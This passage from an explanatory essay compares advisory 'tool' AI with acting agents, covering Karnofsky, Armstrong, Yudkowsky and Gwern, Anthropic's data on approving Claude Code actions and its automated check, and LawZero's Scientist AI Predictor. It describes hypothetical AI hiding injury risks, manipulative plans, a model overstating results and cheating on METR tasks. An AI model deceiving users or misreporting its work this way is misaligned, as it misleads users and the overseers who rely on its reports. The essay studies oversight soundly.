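The European and American rules described above offer her little help. Article 22 is mainly about decisions that organisations make about people, and a training app is unlikely to count as high-risk under the AI Act. The FDA's guidance covers software for health professionals and, as Covington notes, leaves out tools for patients and consumers. She would have to rely on consumer and product liability law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It may let people injured by a defective app claim compensation from its makers without proving negligence, though it is less clear whether bad advice makes an app defective.

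When an official or a clinician chooses for someone else, the person affected cannot refuse the system's recommendation. A loan applicant needs the reasons for the decision and someone with the authority to change it. The SCHUFA judgment is valuable mainly because it helps applicants get the reasons.

Protecting professionals from unfair blame shouldn't leave the people they serve without a remedy. A doctor who had two minutes to check a recommendation may not deserve to lose her licence for following a bad one, but the patient is just as badly hurt. The hospital that set the schedule, or the company that sold the software, can pay compensation even if the doctor did nothing wrong.

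## Whether a powerful adviser is safer than a powerful agent

Some researchers fear that an AI system much more capable than people could do irreversible harm if it pursued the wrong goal. A hospital can compensate a patient for an ordinary mistake, but this harm could be too large for anyone to compensate. One proposal is to let such a system advise but never act.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

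Karnofsky made this proposal in 2012, when he distinguished tools, which report the best action they find, from agents, which execute it. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, and thought an AGI run as a tool would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than one run as an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his argument.

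Karnofsky's reason was that a tool has no motive to trick anyone. Google Maps may misinterpret a request and rank the wrong route first, but it gains nothing if the driver takes it. He expected a much more capable tool to work the same way. People could read its reasoning, test a goal on it before giving that goal to an agent, and ask it how to build agents safely.

Karnofsky also answered three objections. One was that a tool would need to collect data, which is a kind of action. He replied that it could work with the data it had and suggest what else to collect. Another was that AGI would come from software that rewrites itself and becomes an agent along the way. He thought this process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. The last was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that the remedy was security measures to stop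 them. He may be right, but then a safe design protects people only if competitors also use it or somebody stops them from building agents.

### How the danger moves into the summary

Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, imagines asking a superintelligent tool how to prevent human suffering. If the tool offered "kill everyone" and "cure all diseases", people would pick the second. But he expects a real plan to consist of steps like funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician and typing a series of commands. Nobody could tell from the steps where the plan led, so people would have to judge the plan by the tool's summary.

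A rule for what makes a good summary is hard to write. If a summary counts as good when people later agree that it was, a plan that alters their minds until they agree would score well. People can't solve this by comparing sample summaries, because they don't know what the plans behind them would do. They could train the tool on simple problems and spot-check its work, but Armstrong considers that weak protection when a plan affects the whole future.

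He also argues that a search for plans people will carry out favours plans people find attractive. An agent could start on a plan to kill people one by one. If a tool recommended the same plan, its users would stop after the first deaths, so the plan would achieve little and score badly. The highest-scoring plans would be ones that people never want to stop, or don't want to stop until it is too late.

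Whether this happens depends on what the system scores. Suppose the running app counts only minutes saved and can describe programme A with or without its injury risk. The acceptance rates in this example are invented.

| What the screen shows | Minutes saved if she follows it | Runners who accept | Average minutes saved by showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with its injury risk | 6 | 30% | 1.8 |
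| A, without its injury risk | 6 | 90% | **5.4** |
| B, with its injury risk | 4 | 80% | 3.2 |

An app that scores programmes by the second column picks A, and separate code writes the summary. If that code always includes the injury risk, 70% of runners refuse. An app that scores whole screens by the last column picks A and hides the risk, even though it only displays text and nobody programmed it to deceive.

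Commenters on Armstrong's post argued over this difference. One objected that Karnofsky's tool ranks plans by how well they would score if carried out, not by the effect of reporting them. Another replied that the effect does matter if the score depends on how people react to seeing the plan. Karnofsky's definition describes the first kind of tool, and Armstrong's worry applies to the second. A chatbot trained on users' ratings is closer to the second, because people's reactions to its answers have shaped it.

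Armstrong concludes that a tool would be slightly safer than an agent, but not by much.

### Yudkowsky on planning systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation Karnofsky was reviewing. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, calls Karnofsky's tool a "planning Oracle" and says its design leaves four things unexplained: how the tool works out what the user wants, predicts what an action would cause, finds a good plan without checking every possible one, and explains that plan. Google Maps needs only simple versions of these, since the user types in a destination and a line on a map is enough to explain the route.

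Finding a plan for harder problems requires inventing new methods. Computer scientists needed about 30 years to produce a program that could solve any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, and the program still can't find the shortest solution to every position. A system that planned better than people would have to invent methods like these itself. Its plan would then depend on those methods as well as on the user's goal.

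Explaining the plan can be just as hard. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why she should move a pawn, the full answer involves billions of possible move sequences. If a system recommends a DNA sequence because it will produce a protein that cures cancer, people can't verify for themselves how the protein will fold.

Requiring plans that people understand can fail too. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The system tells him he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair. The disease is gone, the cure cost nothing, and the prediction was accurate. A system scored on the accuracy of the user's beliefs could therefore tell him something that comes true because he believes it. If it were scored only on the result, it could tell him something false that led to that result.

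Yudkowsky concludes that building a safe planning Oracle would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He doesn't claim that any particular failure is certain, and he allows that such an Oracle might turn out to be the best design. The disease example supports his conclusion, but Karnofsky's proposal still has an advantage. Someone who gets a strange answer from an adviser can ask a second adviser, whereas an agent may already have acted on the answer.

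### Whether people can check the advice

Another commenter on Armstrong's post suspected that Karnofsky had in mind a system far less powerful than Armstrong's, with reasoning people could read. Armstrong's examples need long chains of inference that nobody can follow. The commenter thought people might record a system's reasoning, or use weaker systems to monitor stronger ones. Someone else cited spam filters, whose method programmers understand well. A third person answered that nearly everything more accurate than a simple spam filter is harder to read.

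The third person's point still holds, since today's chatbots are black boxes. They are also far from a superintelligence whose plans nobody could resist, but a summary can mislead people even without such a plan.

Suppose a manager asks a model to invent a new method for training AI, and the model overstates its experimental results in the write-up. If she reads only the write-up, she will overrate the work, and if the question is new, she has no human result to compare it with. This would be a mild version of Armstrong's problem. The overstatement would mislead her even if the model hadn't chosen its words to get a plan carried out.

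Undetected cheating can also make a model look far more capable than it is. METR (2026) measures tasks by how long they would take a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, as someone who missed the cheating would. METR is especially uncertain about these estimates.

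Some advice is easy to check even if it was hard to work out. A runner who asks for a flat 20-kilometre route can look at the elevations before she leaves. She has no similar way to check a claim that a training programme will injure 5% of runners like her, so her right to refuse that advice protects her much less.

### Why competition favours agents

An adviser that is safer but slower may lose customers to an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argues that agent AIs will be both more intelligent and more economically valuable than tool AIs.

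The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one part of it:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

Here $h$ is the share of the original time spent on human approval, and $s$ is how many times faster everything else becomes. Suppose a job takes an hour, half for the software's work and half for a person's approval.

| Change | Software | Approval | Total | Speed-up |
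|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 1 |
| Software becomes ten times faster | 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 33 minutes | 1.8 |
| Software becomes instantaneous | 0 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 |
| Software becomes instantaneous, and the person makes one three-minute check | 0 | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 20 |

If human approvals take half the total time, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. As the software improves, a company therefore gains more by cutting the approvals. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a firm that waited for a person to approve each trade would be at a crippling disadvantage. The argument is weak for a marathon training programme, which takes a minute to approve and lasts for months.

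People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program suggested moves and the person picked one. Gwern reports that by about 2007, teams increasingly won because the person on the opposing team had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking the wrong square.

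Gwern argues that choosing actions helps a system learn. An agent can decide which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to work on a problem, so it should give better answers than a tool that takes its data as fixed. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent is at least as good as a tool, because it can always do nothing except answer. The proof assumes that the agent learns to recognize when acting doesn't help, and it covers only performance. Some of the extra actions that let an agent do better are harmful, so a more capable agent can still be a worse choice than a tool.

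Yudkowsky noticed that most software already acts without the user's approval, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mix. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and failures that hit many systems at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

### How often people approve what agents do

By 2026, agents had spread quickly in programming, as Gwern had predicted. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show signs of coding-agent use has more than doubled since late 2025. In its sample of Claude Code sessions, Claude took about ten actions per user instruction, on average.

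But people still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that agents' longest stretches of unsupervised work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that models could already work more independently than users let them. Programming suits agents unusually well because programmers can test code and usually undo changes, so these figures may not predict what people will delegate in other fields.

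The approvals seem to protect users very little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) found that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show whether the approvals protect users. Anthropic therefore also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code on a practice project. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

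| | Testers | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands blocked | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89%) |
| Blocked by this reviewer and missed by the other | 6 | 800 |

Testers also became less careful as they went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

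The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own code, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but these problems are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. Weaker evidence from real use also favors the automated check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which method to use, so the manual group may have been doing riskier work.

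People seem to pay much more attention to plans than to individual requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger. Even so, a plan gives the user one decision worth thinking about, which is close to what Karnofsky wanted. But a plan also has the weakness Armstrong described, because a sensible plan to "clean up old files" doesn't show which files the agent will delete.

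In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team users. If the check blocks the agent three times in a row or twenty times in a session, the agent goes back to asking for permission. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For most other steps, one program now approves another's proposed actions, so the user's safety depends on the reviewing program being accurate and honest.

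### A predictor with nothing to gain from its answers

LawZero, a nonprofit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a reviewer that has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for the Predictor, the main part of a design called Scientist AI. The Predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true.

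First, software prepares the training data by converting ordinary text into records of who claimed what. If a shoe company wrote that its shoes prevent injuries, the software records that the company made the claim, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This is meant to let the Predictor explain what people write without learning to imitate them, because imitation can bring in goals that nobody intended. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, could play the part of an agent.

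Training then pushes the Predictor's estimates towards the "Bayesian posterior", the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with many possible explanations of the world and reweighting them by how well they fit the data. The data and the starting assumptions determine how likely $y$ is given $x$, so training does not reward the Predictor for giving a different answer.

The most important rule is that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people see its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. Developers also can't use results from deployment to choose between two versions of the Predictor, although they may add those results to the data for a later version. In the running example, the rule keeps the last column of the table out of training. The Predictor could estimate that 90% of runners would accept programme A if the app hid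 its risk, but training would not reward it for making them accept.

Finally, a guardrail in separate code checks an answer before releasing it. The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the specified harm too far even with the guardrail in place:

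$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

If randomly initialised Predictors were sorted, before any training, into groups with similar total error, $R$ would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short once $C$ and $R$ are defined, so the safety case depends on the reasons for thinking both are small. Bengio and colleagues expect $C$ to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful results, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. They expect $R$ to be small because serious harm would take many false safety ratings that fit together. For example, suppose the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and seriously harming 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 crucial replies to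 each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$.

They stress that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The caveat matters because a neural network's mistakes often have a common cause. A Predictor that wrongly treated all encouragement as harmless might make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason. If 1% of Predictors had this flaw, $R$ would be at least 1%.

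Nobody can yet calculate $R$ or $C$. Experiments could show that $R$ is too large, but they couldn't prove on their own that it is small. The safety case also makes several other assumptions:

- Software can separate claims from facts reliably. The paper lists requirements for this step but doesn't provide a finished method.
- The Predictor learns what statements about the world mean, including in fields where nearly all the data are people's claims.
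- Nobody has rigged the data or the starting assumptions.
- Answers that are acceptable one at a time don't add up to serious harm.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that its argument covers only the risk that the Predictor develops hidden goals. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that use the Predictor. The paper also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be false when someone asks whether her father's slurred speech is an emergency.

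Despite these gaps, Bengio and colleagues' proposal improves on Karnofsky's. He inferred from ordinary software that a tool would have no reason to trick people, while they describe how training could create such a reason and propose a rule to prevent it.

### Asking the predictor what to do

The Predictor can estimate how likely a runner is to get hurt on programme A. Choosing a programme for her also requires someone to decide how bad an injury would be. A prescriptive system could run the Predictor on programmes A, B and C, score each one using the weight the runner gives to injury, and recommend the one with the best score. The goal would then be in a short piece of code that people can read and change, instead of hidden in the model.

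Mistakes become more dangerous when the system searches through many possible actions. Suppose one plan in every 100,000 is harmful but the Predictor rates it safe and excellent. If the app compares three programmes, the chance that one of them is such a plan is about 0.003%. If it searches a million plans, it will probably find about ten and rank them near the top. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier proposal for Scientist AI, calls such results "false treasures", which exist only in the model. It proposes averaging over every plausible explanation of the data, so that a plan scores well only if it looks good under most of them. That should make false treasures rarer, but it won't help if all the explanations share a mistake.

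Some predictions also change what they predict. Suppose that 90% of runners finish a marathon if they are told they have a 90% chance, because the forecast encourages them, but only 40% finish if they are told 40%, because it discourages them. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy can't determine which one to give. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the code around the Predictor, which has to follow rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. Choosing the 90% forecast would probably be kind, but it is a decision about what should happen to the runners.

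The Predictor can become part of an agent without any change to its training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, then have other software carry out each answer. Years earlier, a commenter on Karnofsky's argument had similarly said that people could turn a tool into an agent fairly easily.

LawZero also wants to use the Predictor to restrain agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor forecasts what the patch would do, and other code allows the installation only if the forecast meets safety limits. The Predictor is still an adviser here, but it advises a program, which won't become less careful about checking as a tired person might. People have to set the limits in advance, including how much risk of a failed patch they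 will accept.
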